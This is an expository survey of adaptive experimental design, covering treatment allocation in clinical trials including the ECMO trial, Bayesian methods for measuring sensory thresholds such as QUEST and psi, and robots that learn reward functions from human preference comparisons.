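Researchers can compromise by moving only part of the way from an equal split towards the estimated one. Cai and Rafi tried several methods in simulations and preferred raising the estimated ratio to a power below 1. Suppose researchers take the square root of the estimated ratio in the example with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The variance times N is then 9.2 if the pilot is exactly right and 11.4 if it gets the ratio backwards, compared with 9 and 13.5 when they use the full estimated ratio.

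### Updating the split after every patient

A pilot fixes the split once, so later patients can't correct a mistake. Dai, Gradu and Harshaw (2023), in *Clip-OGD*, propose a design that changes the probability of each treatment after every outcome. It increases the probability of the treatment the patient just received, by an amount proportional to the square of the outcome and larger if that treatment was unlikely. (The ideal split here depends on average squared outcomes instead of standard deviations, because the design uses a different estimate of the effect.)

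The design also limits how far the probability can move, and these limits widen slowly. The first patient has a 50 percent chance of each treatment. In a trial of 4,000 patients with the recommended settings, the probability must stay between 35 and 65 percent at the tenth patient, 24 and 76 percent at the hundredth, and 14 and 86 percent at the last. A few extreme early outcomes therefore can't produce an extreme split, and later outcomes have time to reverse their effect.

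Dai and colleagues prove that the variance under Clip-OGD approaches the Neyman minimum in large trials, even if early patients differ from later ones. A pilot followed by a fixed split has no such guarantee. They expanded data from an experiment with clients of an Egyptian microfinance organisation to 14,445 simulated participants and tested both designs on it. The pilot design did about as well as an equal split. When they reversed the treatment effect for the first 100 participants, the pilot design did worse than an equal split even in large samples, while Clip-OGD's performance hardly changed.

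Clip-OGD needed about 4,000 participants to match an equal split. Its cautious start protects against bad early estimates, but its continual adjustments add variance. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't settle whether adaptive designs help in small samples.

Later work extends these guarantees. *Sigmoid-FTRL* (2025) develops an adaptive design for estimators that also use background information about participants. It notes that the estimated effect may not reach the lowest possible variance even if the treatment probabilities approach the ideal ones. *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments* (2026) studies a plug-in rule that updates the split after each batch of participants. It proves that the excess variance is at most proportional to the squared error of the estimates, provided the average squared outcomes stay between fixed positive limits. Small errors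 therefore add very little variance. In the example above, overestimating the ratio by 10 percent raises the variance by 0.2 percent. The result is less reassuring for a first batch of ten patients, whose estimates can be wrong by a factor of two.

### Favouring the treatment that is doing better

The most precise split can be hard to defend to patients. If two treatments succeed 60 and 90 percent of the time, outcomes vary more under the worse treatment, so Neyman allocation gives it to 62 percent of the patients.

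*Response-adaptive randomisation* is any method of changing the treatment probabilities as outcomes come in, usually to give more patients the treatment that is doing better. In 1933 William Thompson proposed giving each treatment with a probability equal to the current Bayesian probability that it is the best. This softens a best-estimate rule by giving the treatment that looks worse some chance of selection.

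Dai and colleagues prove that treating trial patients well conflicts in general with estimating the effect precisely. If a rule always makes the average loss from using the worse treatment shrink towards zero as a trial grows, then in some cases the variance of its effect estimate falls more slowly than 1/N. This happens because the rule gives the worse treatment to a shrinking share of patients, so the estimate for that treatment improves too slowly.

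### One infant on conventional treatment

*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes the best-known example, a trial at the University of Michigan. The patients were newborns with failing lungs who, by the doctors' criteria, had at least an 80 percent chance of dying. The new treatment was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Earlier results had convinced the doctors that ECMO probably saved lives, so they were reluctant to withhold it from half the infants.

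The statisticians used a rule called *randomised play-the-winner*, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn started with one ball for each treatment. For each infant, they drew a ball, put it back, and assigned the treatment it represented. They added an ECMO ball whenever an infant survived on ECMO or died on conventional treatment, and a conventional ball whenever an infant survived on conventional treatment or died on ECMO. Randomisation would stop once they had added ten balls of one type.

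The first infant got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died, so the odds for the third were three to one in favour of ECMO. Every later infant got ECMO. All 11 infants on ECMO survived to leave hospital, although three died later.

The rule could easily produce this outcome. If ECMO always worked and conventional treatment always failed, it would put at most one of the first ten infants on conventional treatment in 36 percent of trials. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that it would have been better to start with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, that figure falls to 13 percent.

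They concluded that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival", but one death is very weak evidence about the death rate on conventional treatment. Even if that rate were only 20 percent, there would have been a one-in-five chance of seeing that death. Their case depended mainly on evidence from outside the randomised comparison. Before their hospital used ECMO, more than 90 percent of infants who met the criteria had died there. After the trial, eight more infants survived on ECMO and two who didn't get it died. From the 19 survivors out of 19 on ECMO, they calculated with 99 percent confidence that the true survival rate was at least 78.5 percent.

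That is strong evidence about ECMO, but it relies on a comparison with the historical death rate. Bartlett and colleagues recognised that the comparison depended on whether their criteria selected infants at such high risk.

The imbalance helped motivate a second American trial with fixed randomisation (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*). In its randomised phase, all nine infants on ECMO and six of the ten on conventional treatment survived. The evidence remained controversial enough to justify the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996). About a third of the infants assigned to ECMO died, compared with nearly 60 percent of those assigned to conventional care. Bartlett and colleagues were right that ECMO saved lives, but survival on conventional treatment in both later trials was much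 higher than the 10 percent they had expected. The trials differed in their patients and hospitals, and such differences are why a trial needs its own comparison group.

### How often the worse treatment gets more patients

Larger trials can also give more patients the worse treatment. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014), in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, simulated trials of up to 200 patients in which one treatment succeeded 25 percent of the time and the other 35 percent. Under Thompson's rule, the better treatment got an average of 66 more patients than the worse one. But in 14 percent of trials, the worse treatment got over 20 more patients than the better one.

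These trials usually went wrong early. If the better treatment has a few failures at the start, the rule gives it to fewer patients, so its estimated success rate stays low and uncertain. The rule never stops trying it and would eventually correct the mistake, but a trial of 200 patients may end first. Thompson's rule also identified the better treatment in only 30 percent of trials, compared with 46 percent for an equal split with the same stopping rule.

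Thompson's rule performed even worse when the patients changed over time. Thall and colleagues simulated two equally good treatments whose success rates both rose by 20 percentage points during the trial. This change increased the share of trials that wrongly declared a difference from 18 to 36 percent under Thompson's rule, but hardly affected it under an equal split. The errors increased because a treatment that got more of the later patients also got more of those who would have done well anyway.

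Defenders reply that these results concern particular rules. Viele (2019), who works for a company that designs adaptive trials, points out that the simulated trials began adapting very early. Robertson and colleagues ran their own simulations with the same success rates and 200 patients. They also found a 14 percent risk under Thompson's rule, but the risk was 7 percent when a coin was tossed for each patient, and 1 percent or less under four other adaptive rules. With 654 patients, enough for an equal split to detect the difference 80 percent of the time, the risk under Thompson's rule was much lower. When the better treatment succeeded more than about 40 percent of the time, coin tosses produced large imbalances more often than every adaptive rule did.

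Robertson and colleagues also cite a figure of up to 43 percent from the earlier simulations, but it comes from a case where the two treatments were equally good, so there was no worse treatment to favour.

Their reply shows that adaptive randomisation need not carry a large risk, but the safest rules also adapt very little. One of the four, randomised play-the-winner, assigns only 54 percent of patients to the better treatment in the long run when the success rates are 25 and 35 percent. In a trial of 200 patients, about seven more people would get the better treatment than with an equal split, which would produce less than one extra success on average. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off. In their simulations, the rules that produced the most successes also had the highest risk of a large imbalance.

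### Burn-in periods, limits and the equal split

Trial designers can delay adaptation with a *burn-in*, an initial period in which patients are equally likely to get either treatment. In the simulations by Thall and colleagues, a burn-in of 20 patients reduced the risk of a large imbalance under Thompson's rule from 14 to 8 percent.

A longer burn-in gives more protection but leaves fewer patients to benefit from adapting. The ADORE trial, described in *Assessment of DHA on reducing early preterm birth*, compared two doses of a supplement for pregnant women and planned to enrol 150 women in each group before adapting. When a reviewer objected that this was too soon, the researchers simulated a burn-in of 300 per group. The expected share of women on the better dose fell from 60 to 56 percent while the total sample size hardly changed, and the researchers kept the shorter burn-in.

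Designers can also limit the treatment probabilities throughout the trial, a form of forced exploration. *Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients* averages the adaptive allocation with an equal one. With a simple average, a 90:10 split becomes 70:30, and neither treatment's share falls below a quarter. Researchers keep collecting data on a treatment that started badly, but at least a quarter of patients get the worse treatment even when the evidence against it is strong.

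For two treatments, an equal split is hard to improve on. It needs no guess, and when the goal is to estimate a difference in means, its efficiency is never below 50 percent, whereas the badly placed doses in the toxicologist's experiment had an efficiency of 7 percent or less. With success rates of 25 and 35 percent, the ideal split is 48:52, but an equal split is already 99.8 percent efficient, so almost no pilot would be worth running just to find the ideal split.

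An equal split can even be better for patients in the trial. In *Worth Adapting?*, Lee, Chen and Yin compared equal and adaptive randomisation at the same error rates. Equal randomisation generally needed fewer patients, so fewer went without a response to treatment.

The case for adapting is stronger when there are several new treatments. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* recommends considering fixed or fairly restricted allocation for two treatments. For several treatments with a shared control group, it suggests that researchers may do better to fix a relatively high share for that group and adapt the other shares. Thall and colleagues also make an exception for early dose-finding trials. There the usual alternative is a best-estimate rule, and some randomisation makes the trial less likely to get stuck on a poor dose.

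## Measuring a sensory threshold with adaptive stimuli

A hearing test poses much the same planning problem as the toxicologist's experiment, with few of the ethical difficulties of a drug trial. Testing another tone takes a few seconds, a tone that is too quiet harms nobody, and one person can give dozens of answers. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, can therefore choose each stimulus purely for what they expect to learn from it.

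They describe a person by a *psychometric function*, the probability of a correct answer at stimulus strength x:

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the logistic. The *threshold* is the stimulus strength at which F is one half, and the *slope* is how steeply F rises there. The *guess rate* γ is the accuracy of someone who perceives nothing. In a common test, a faint tone plays in one of two intervals and the person says which, so γ is 50 percent. The *lapse rate* λ is how often the person gets even the strongest stimulus wrong. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* attributes lapses to inattention, blinks and finger errors, and puts their probability below 5 percent.

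Guessing makes each answer less informative. With a logistic F and no lapses, one answer in a two-interval test has Fisher information F²(1−F)/(1+F) about the threshold, when the threshold is measured in logits. This peaks at 0.090, at the tone level where the person is right 81 percent of the time. The information in a yes/no response from an insect peaks at 0.25, so the hearing test needs about 2.8 times as many answers for the same precision, even if the tester sets every tone at the most informative level.

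### QUEST and the psi method

In 1983 Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published QUEST, a Bayesian procedure that treats the slope, guess rate and lapse rate as known and estimates only the threshold. After each answer, it updates a prior over possible thresholds and sets the next stimulus at the most probable one. QUEST is close to a plug-in rule because the most informative stimulus is near the threshold.

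The most probable threshold can change sharply between trials early in a test. If the prior is flat and the first answer is correct, the lowest threshold on the list becomes the most probable, because it makes a correct answer most likely. The posterior mean moves much less. According to the documentation of Psychtoolbox, a software package for running such experiments, Pelli in 1987 and King-Smith and colleagues in 1994 recommended the mean. ZEST, a variant of QUEST, presents the mean as the next stimulus.

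Fixing the slope in advance saves trials, but according to *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, a wrong value can bias the threshold estimate. *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain* reports that estimating the threshold takes about 30 trials, while estimating the slope with comparable accuracy takes about 500.

The *psi method*, which Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler introduced in 1999, estimates both the threshold and the slope. It keeps a probability for every pair of threshold and slope on a grid. Before each trial, it computes the posterior that would follow a correct or a wrong answer to each available stimulus. It then chooses the stimulus with the lowest expected posterior entropy, which is also the one with the highest expected information gain. The simulations in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection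 and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* used 79 thresholds and 12 slopes, or 948 pairs.

### One psi update by hand

Four pairs of threshold and slope are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the threshold is at level 2 or level 4, and the logit of F rises by 1 (shallow) or 3 (steep) per level. The guess rate is 50 percent and the lapse rate is 2 percent. Each pair starts with a probability of 25 percent, so the starting entropy is 2 bits. The first four rows of the table show the probability of a correct answer, in percent.

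| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2, shallow | 74 | 85 | 92 | 96 |
| Threshold 2, steep | 74 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Threshold 4, shallow | 56 | 63 | 74 | 85 |
| Threshold 4, steep | 50 | 52 | 74 | 96 |
| Predicted accuracy (average) | 63 | 74 | 85 | 94 |
| Expected entropy afterwards (bits) | 1.964 | 1.876 | 1.927 | 1.973 |

To get the figure for level 3, we multiply each pair's prior by the probability of the answer under that pair, then divide by the sum of these products. This gives the two possible posteriors, again in percent.

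| | Prior | After a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2, shallow | 25 | 29 | 14 |
| Threshold 2, steep | 25 | 32 | 4 |
| Threshold 4, shallow | 25 | 21 | 36 |
| Threshold 4, steep | 25 | 18 | 46 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2 | 1.960 | 1.638 |

At level 3, the predicted chance of a correct answer is 74 percent, so the expected entropy is 0.74 × 1.960 + 0.26 × 1.638, or 1.876 bits. No other level gives a lower expected entropy, so the psi method presents level 3.

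A wrong answer removes 0.36 bits of uncertainty and a correct one only 0.04, because people who hear nothing still guess correctly half the time. The method therefore gets the most information from errors, even though some of them are lapses.

### How an early lapse misdirects the test

In the earlier example, the threshold has eight equally likely positions. Suppose the true threshold is 2, and a person is right 98 percent of the time at or above the threshold and 50 percent of the time below it. The most informative first tone is level 5. If the person answers correctly, the test moves down to level 4.

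But if the person's attention wanders and the first answer is wrong, the next tone is level 7, because an error at level 5 is 25 times as likely if the threshold is above 5. Even if every later answer is correct, the rule presents level 6 four times and level 5 four times, so it reaches level 4 on the eleventh trial instead of the second. Recovery is slow because a correct answer to a tone above the threshold changes the odds by a factor of only 1.96.

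If the researcher had assumed a lapse rate of zero, the single error would have ruled out levels 1 to 5, and no later answer could have restored their probability. After five more correct answers, the posterior probability of level 6 would be 91 percent, so a test that stops once the uncertainty is small might stop and report level 6, which is four levels too high.

A narrow prior centered on the wrong level has the same effect. After the lapse in the first version of the example, the posterior puts 94 percent of its weight on levels 6, 7 and 8. A researcher who uses that distribution as a prior will begin at level 7 and take the same slow route down, even if the person never lapses.

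Real psychometric functions are smooth, so a model without lapses rarely assigns an answer a probability of exactly zero. But for a stimulus six logits above the threshold, it assigns a wrong answer a probability of only 0.12 percent. Assuming a 2 percent lapse rate raises that to 2.1 percent, which makes such an error much weaker evidence of a high threshold.

Ignoring lapses distorts the threshold estimate less in a long test. A rule that assumes no lapses and keeps testing where it predicts 75 percent accuracy tends to settle at the level where the person actually scores 75 percent. For someone with a lapse rate of 5 percent, that level is only 0.22 logits above the threshold. The slope estimate is more easily distorted, because a shallow curve can also explain the errors that lapses cause at high levels.

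### Learning about lapses only when it helps

A psi run supplies little data for estimating the lapse rate, because it concentrates trials on the informative middle of the curve, while lapses are easiest to see at levels where the person would otherwise be right every time. Prins, in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, reports that fitting the lapse rate after such a run leaves the bias in place and may make it worse. Having the psi method estimate the lapse rate during the run has the opposite drawback, since it then uses many trials to measure people's carelessness.

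Prins proposed the *psi-marginal method* in 2013 as a compromise. It keeps a joint posterior over threshold, slope and lapse rate, but sums the probabilities over all lapse rates before calculating the entropy of each possible posterior, so only uncertainty about the threshold and slope counts. The method still presents a very strong stimulus when learning about lapses is the best way to reduce that uncertainty. For example, if someone has just missed a fairly loud tone, either their threshold is high or they lapse often, and a very loud tone can help distinguish the two.

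A researcher who cares only about the threshold can treat the slope the same way. In Prins's simulations, this changed the placement of the stimuli and made the threshold estimate more precise and the slope estimate less precise.

Lapses cause the same difficulty in tasks with more than two possible answers. In 2018 Ji Hyun Bak and Jonathan Pillow developed an adaptive method for these tasks, with a model that includes lapses. In simulated experiments based on data from macaques judging the direction of motion, their method needed substantially fewer trials than choosing stimuli at random.

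### Trial counts, bias and recovery

Alcalá Quintana and García Pérez (2004), in *The role of parametric assumptions in adaptive Bayesian estimation*, simulated many variants of threshold-only procedures. The best started with a flat prior, presented each stimulus at the mean of the current distribution, and used the final mean as the threshold estimate. It was unbiased after ten trials. Its standard error was 0.617 divided by the square root of the number of trials, so going from 20 trials to 80 halves the standard error. Other variants were biased and less precise.

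They also found that the assumed curve should have larger parameter values than the real one. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) followed similar advice in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*. Earlier work had tested 71 people and measured an average spread of 1, but they set the spread in ZEST to 2 because this produced less bias in their simulations. The larger spread makes the assumed curve more gradual, so a surprising answer has less effect on the estimate.

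Chopin and colleagues simulated people judging depth from the small differences between the two eyes' images. They compared five adaptive methods with *constant stimuli*, a fixed set of levels in random order, and ran 2,000 tests for each of 13 thresholds. All the adaptive methods had flat priors and began with twelve fixed stimuli, from very easy to very hard. Starting this way limits how much any single early answer affects the choice of stimuli.

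When the assumed curve had the right shape, every adaptive method brought the median bias below 1 percent within 60 trials. With constant stimuli, the bias stayed above 3.5 percent. Psi-marginal was about as precise after 60 trials as the original psi method was after 120.

The results were very different when the assumed curve had the wrong shape. Some people lose the impression of depth when the difference between the images gets too large, so their accuracy rises and then falls again. No steadily rising curve can fit such answers, and methods that assumed one had median biases above 4,000 percent for these simulated people. Doubling the number of trials hardly helped. Constant stimuli failed as well, so the main cause is misspecification rather than the adaptive choice of stimuli.

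Allowing the curve to fall again brought the median bias below 5 percent for every method, but made it harder to detect people who were answering at random. The effect was small for psi-marginal. In 60-trial tests, it assigned a measurable threshold to about 4 percent of simulated random responders, compared with almost none under the simpler model. With 120 trials, the figure was about 0.15 percent. The original psi method failed to detect more than a fifth of the random responders.

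Recent experiments with people use tests of similar length or shorter. *Resolution limit of the eye* (2025) estimated each threshold from 30 to 50 QUEST trials and stopped early if the posterior standard deviation fell to 0.07. *Examining the relationship between ssVEP and psychophysical measures of contrast sensitivity* (2026) used tests of 60 QUEST trials, ran each test twice, and gave people ten practice trials before most tests. Repeating a test helps guard against a lapse at the start, which is unlikely to happen both times. Checking the posterior standard deviation doesn't, because it is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it.

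Nobody knows a real person's true threshold, but researchers can check whether the fitted curve predicts new answers. *The respiratory cycle modulates distinct dynamics of affective and perceptual decision-making* (2025) used 50 psi trials to estimate the strength at which each person would judge moving dots correctly 75 percent of the time. In later trials at that strength, average accuracy was 74 percent. That is a good result for the group, but an average can hide estimates that were too high for some people and too low for others. Unlike most simulated observers, people also tire during long sessions, which can make their measured thresholds drift upwards.

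### When choosing for information is certain to work

Paninski (2005) proved in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design* that, under the conditions below, a rule that always picks the stimulus with the highest expected information gain will find the true parameters. More precisely, the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of the true parameters, however small, approaches one.

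| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The true parameters are in the model, and the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of them | A prior that rules out the truth, or a person with lapses in a model without them |
| The possible parameters form a closed and bounded set | Estimates that run off to infinity |
| A small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the log-probability of any answer | Curves that jump suddenly |
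| For every false parameter value, some stimulus has different answer probabilities from those under the true value | Parameters that no experiment could tell apart |
| Any endless series of stimuli includes some that act almost alike | An unlimited supply of stimuli that each reveal something new |

The rule is also efficient if the curves are somewhat smoother and some mix of stimuli carries information about all the parameters at once. In large samples, the posterior is then approximately normal, and no mix of stimuli could give its covariance matrix a smaller determinant. The rule is therefore eventually as precise as the locally optimal design under the D-criterion for the true parameters, without anyone having to guess those parameters.

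In a yes/no test with a logistic curve, if the tester picks levels at random from a range L logits wide, centred on the threshold, the average information per trial is close to 1/L, since the area under p(1−p) is 1. The best level gives ¼. Random levels therefore need five times as many trials for a range of 20 logits, and ten times as many for 40. Paninski shows that, in general, the advantage of adaptive levels grows in proportion to the steepness of the curve relative to the range.

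Most experiments on perception meet the conditions, but Paninski gives two examples where the rule fails without them. In one, a person has two separate thresholds, which we can imagine as one for each ear. Accuracy is 50 percent below each threshold and jumps to a known higher value above it, say 90 percent for the left ear and 70 percent for the right.

Because the curve jumps, the tester can always find a level that the left ear has a 54 percent probability of hearing, however narrow the remaining range. A test at that level always yields 0.148 bits, while the best test of the right ear yields 0.030 bits. The rule therefore tests the left ear forever, which gives its threshold to more and more decimal places but provides no information about the right ear. Testing with randomly chosen tones would find both thresholds.

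This cannot happen on a smooth curve, because tests of the left ear become less informative as its threshold becomes clearer. For the jumping curve, Paninski suggests using a grid. Once the left threshold is known to the nearest grid point, further tests of that ear provide no information about it, so the rule switches ears. The psi method already uses a grid.

The other example has infinitely many unknown quantities, each with a standard normal prior, and the noise in every measurement has variance 1. The first measurement of a quantity yields 0.50 bits and a second would yield 0.29, so the rule always moves on to a quantity it has not measured yet. It gathers information at a steady rate, but the variance of each estimate never falls below one half. Paninski suggests limiting the rule to a finite set of quantities that grows slowly, or occasionally picking a measurement at random, which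 is forced exploration again.

These failures come from a rule designed only to gather information, whereas the advertiser in Kaji and colleagues' model got stuck while seeking profit.

### Priors learned from other people

Flat priors are safe, but researchers who use them need the first trials to relearn what is true of almost everyone. In 2014 Woojae Kim and colleagues proposed *hierarchical adaptive design*, which estimates the prior from earlier participants. Researchers fit one model to all the earlier data to estimate how thresholds and other parameters vary in the population. They use the resulting distribution as the prior for the next person, and the adaptive method then chooses stimuli as usual. In simulated tests of contrast sensitivity, this gave more accurate estimates than a vague prior did from the same number of trials.

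The number of trials such a prior saves depends on how similar people's thresholds are. A well-placed trial in a two-interval test provides information of 0.09, so the prior saves about 11 trials if thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 logit across the population, and fewer than three if the standard deviation is 2 logits. The saving doesn't grow with the length of the test, so it matters most for people who can't sit through many trials, such as small children.

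The prior makes the test less accurate for people with unusual thresholds. If the population standard deviation is 1 logit, the prior pulls the estimate from a 30-trial test about 27 percent of the way towards the population average. For someone whose threshold is three logits above average, that is an error of 0.81 logits, whereas a test without the prior would have a standard error of about 0.61. After 100 trials the pull falls to 0.30 logits. This calculation understates the prior's effect, because it assumes well-placed stimuli, and the prior would start the test at the wrong level. About one person in 370 is at least three logits from the average in a normally distributed population, but these are the people a clinic needs to identify.

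The contrast sensitivity test qCSF, which clinics adopted quickly, relies on a strong prior from normative data. Chopin and colleagues consider such a prior appropriate if everyone's sensitivity follows the same general curve. For depth perception they kept flat priors, because nobody knows how many people have curves that fall again.

Researchers can also base the starting point on earlier results and still keep the prior wide. In *Perceiving inter-leg speed differences while walking on a split-belt treadmill* (2025), people had to notice when the belts under their two feet moved at different speeds. The first guess for the threshold, 0.1 metres per second, came from earlier experiments, but the prior's standard deviation was 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 would have been only one standard deviation from the guess.

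### Looking more than one trial ahead

Like the plug-in rule, the psi method chooses each stimulus as if it were the last, so it can miss stimuli that would make later answers more useful.

For example, suppose a researcher cares only about the threshold and starts with independent priors for the threshold and the lapse rate. A very loud tone, which is audible whatever the threshold, then has zero expected information gain about the threshold, so psi-marginal will not present it first. But the response to that tone would help the researcher estimate the lapse rate, which would help in interpreting every later error. Only a method that looks at least two trials ahead can take this benefit into account.

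The computation needed to plan ahead grows quickly. With 79 stimuli and two possible answers, looking one trial ahead means calculating 158 posteriors, and looking two ahead means almost 25,000. Chopin and colleagues looked only one trial ahead because a 2017 study by Clement Doire and colleagues had found that looking two ahead was no better. That agrees with the decay experiments by Gautier and Pronzato, where planning for future learning hardly reduced the error. For sensory thresholds, the assumed curve and the treatment of lapses matter far more than how many trials ahead the method looks.

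## Robots that learn a reward function from comparisons

A robot carrying a cup of coffee across a desk has to trade off goals such as keeping the cup upright and staying clear of a laptop. Few people could write the right trade-off as a formula, but most can watch two motions and say which they prefer. Each comparison serves the same purpose as a tone in a hearing test, and the robot has to choose which two motions to show before it has learned what the person wants.

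The usual model describes each motion ξ by a short list of numbers Φ(ξ), its *features*, such as its average distance from the laptop. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, w·Φ(ξ), and the weights w are the unknown parameter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the person prefers motion A to motion B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B))))

The robot starts with a prior over w, shows a pair, updates the prior by Bayes' rule and uses the result to choose the next pair.

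### Two rules for choosing the next pair

In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed a rule called *volume removal*. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every candidate w by the chance of that answer under w. Before the robot rescales these products to add up to 1, their total has fallen, and volume removal picks the pair with the largest expected fall. If p̄ is the chance of answer A averaged over the robot's current belief, the expected fall is

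1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)² = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

This is largest when p̄ is one half, so the rule selects pairs whose answer the robot can't predict, whatever the reason.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, pointed out that two identical motions get the highest possible score. Every candidate w predicts a coin toss, so every candidate loses half its probability. After rescaling, the belief is exactly what it was before. They proposed using expected information gain instead, as the psi method does for sensory thresholds. For a comparison it equals

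H(p̄) − average over w of H(p_w)

where p_w is the chance of answer A under w. H(p̄) measures how unsure the robot is of the answer. The average measures how unsure it would still be if it knew w, because the person might be nearly indifferent.

Their example is a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, at anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. With volume removal, the robot may ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which look the same. Suppose the person's favourite speed is either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and the reward falls by one unit for every metre per second away from it.

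| Speeds shown | Chance of choosing the slower motion if the favourite is 2 | The same if the favourite is 8 | Volume-removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 (either one) | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| 3 and 7 | 98% | 2% | 0.500 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 6 | 95% | 1% | 0.499 | 0.83 |

Volume removal gives the first three pairs the same score, and it ranks two identical motions above the choice between 1 and 6, which would resolve nearly all the uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the rule had still worked in practice because the highest-scoring pair is hard to find. The software often stops at a pair that only scores higher than its neighbours, and such a pair may well be informative.

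For this model, the Fisher information matrix of one comparison is p(1−p) ΔΦ ΔΦᵀ, where ΔΦ is the difference in features between the two motions. Two nearly identical motions make a bad question because ΔΦ is almost zero, even though the weight p(1−p) is near its maximum. Once the robot has a fair estimate of w, a good pair consists of two very different motions that the person likes about equally.

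In simulations with 100 random users for each of four tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that learning the reward was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four. They then tested both rules on people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in a random order and without knowing which rule had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions easier. In the simulated tasks, participants also compared the final motions and preferred the one based on information gain.

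Bıyık and colleagues prove that, with a finite list of pairs, a robot that chooses each question as if it were the last can gather 95 percent as much information as the best possible sequence would by asking about three times as many questions. The proof defines information in terms of the robot's own model and starting belief, so the guarantee is no help if either is badly wrong.

### When the starting belief comes from a poor lesson

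Suppose the robot considers two possibilities. Either the person doesn't care how close the robot comes to people, or the person does care and would choose the more distant of two motions 90 percent of the time. If the robot considers these equally likely, a question about distance has an expected information gain of 0.15 bits. If it starts out 99 percent sure that the person doesn't care, the gain falls to 0.005 bits, and the robot will ask about almost anything else first. If the person does care, the robot then needs about a dozen answers about distance to reach even odds.

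Robots can acquire such beliefs from demonstrations. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines demonstrations with comparisons, and later methods use the demonstrations to set the starting belief. But a person who guides a robot arm by hand can't pay attention to everything. If they concentrate on keeping the arm away from the laptop, they may let it pass close to people, and the robot may infer that this is fine.

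Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to correct the robot's belief before the first comparison. An earlier method of theirs sorts the features into those the person taught well, those the demonstrations left unclear, and those that don't matter for the task. It detects the unclear ones from statistical patterns in the demonstrations and uses a language model to pick out the irrelevant ones. The robot then keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, resets the unclear ones to a flat prior, and holds the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. Questions chosen by information gain are then mostly about the unclear features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about them.

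They tested this on two simulated tasks, carrying a utensil near a stove and carrying a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each had four features that mattered and four distracting objects, and one or two of the relevant features were missing from the lesson. The score was the true reward of the 20 motions that the learned reward ranked highest. Over all 20 combinations of task and missing features, the edited prior scored 13.0 percent higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3 percent higher after ten. The largest gap in any single combination was 30.8 percent, after four questions in the stove task.

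Much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence. A version that only held the irrelevant weights near zero beat the standard method but did worse than the full edit. But if the robot wrongly labels a well-taught feature as unclear, the edit discards a good estimate, and the robot has to ask more questions to recover it.

Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell the person which feature it was uncertain about and ask them to focus on it. Twelve people tried all four combinations of edited or unedited prior, with and without this explanation. After ten questions per task, the edited prior and the explanation had each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it by more than the sum of the separate gains. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, but the edited prior did not affect workload. However,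 the robot in this study had no uncertainty about which feature was unclear, and the experimenters had told participants what preferences to have, so the study doesn't show how well either method works when the robot identifies the wrong feature.

In the simulations, the explanations had a drawback. When only one feature was unclear, they raised the score at first, but it later declined. Someone who judges two motions only by their distance from people gives no information about how much that distance matters compared with spilling the coffee. Some participants noticed this too, including one who wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

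### Eight comparisons that fix the search

Unlike a weighted sum of a few features, a neural network that computes rewards directly from the robot's state has thousands of unknowns, and keeping a full probability distribution over all of them takes a great deal of computation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids this by using a small warm-up to choose which changes to the network the robot will consider.

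Their method, PreferenceEKF, starts with eight comparisons that already have answers. It trains the network on them for 420 steps and saves 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way. From these snapshots it extracts the 200 directions in which the parameters varied most. From then on, the parameters are always

θ = θ* + Az

where θ* is the last snapshot, the columns of A are the 200 directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers. An extended Kalman filter, which keeps a normal distribution over z and adjusts it after every answer, does all the later learning. However many questions follow, the network can't leave the region that θ* and A define.

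PreferenceEKF did as well as or better than four alternatives on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, and it ran about five times as fast as the common approach of training several networks. It learned slightly faster with questions chosen for information gain than with random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Basing a permanent restriction on only eight comparisons could be a problem if those comparisons are unrepresentative. Zhou and Biyik's ablation study varies the number of directions and how they are found, but not the quality of the eight comparisons. The closest they come to testing a bad start is producing the snapshots with Adam, a different training algorithm, which led to poor results. They suspect Adam's snapshots varied too little to span a useful set of directions.

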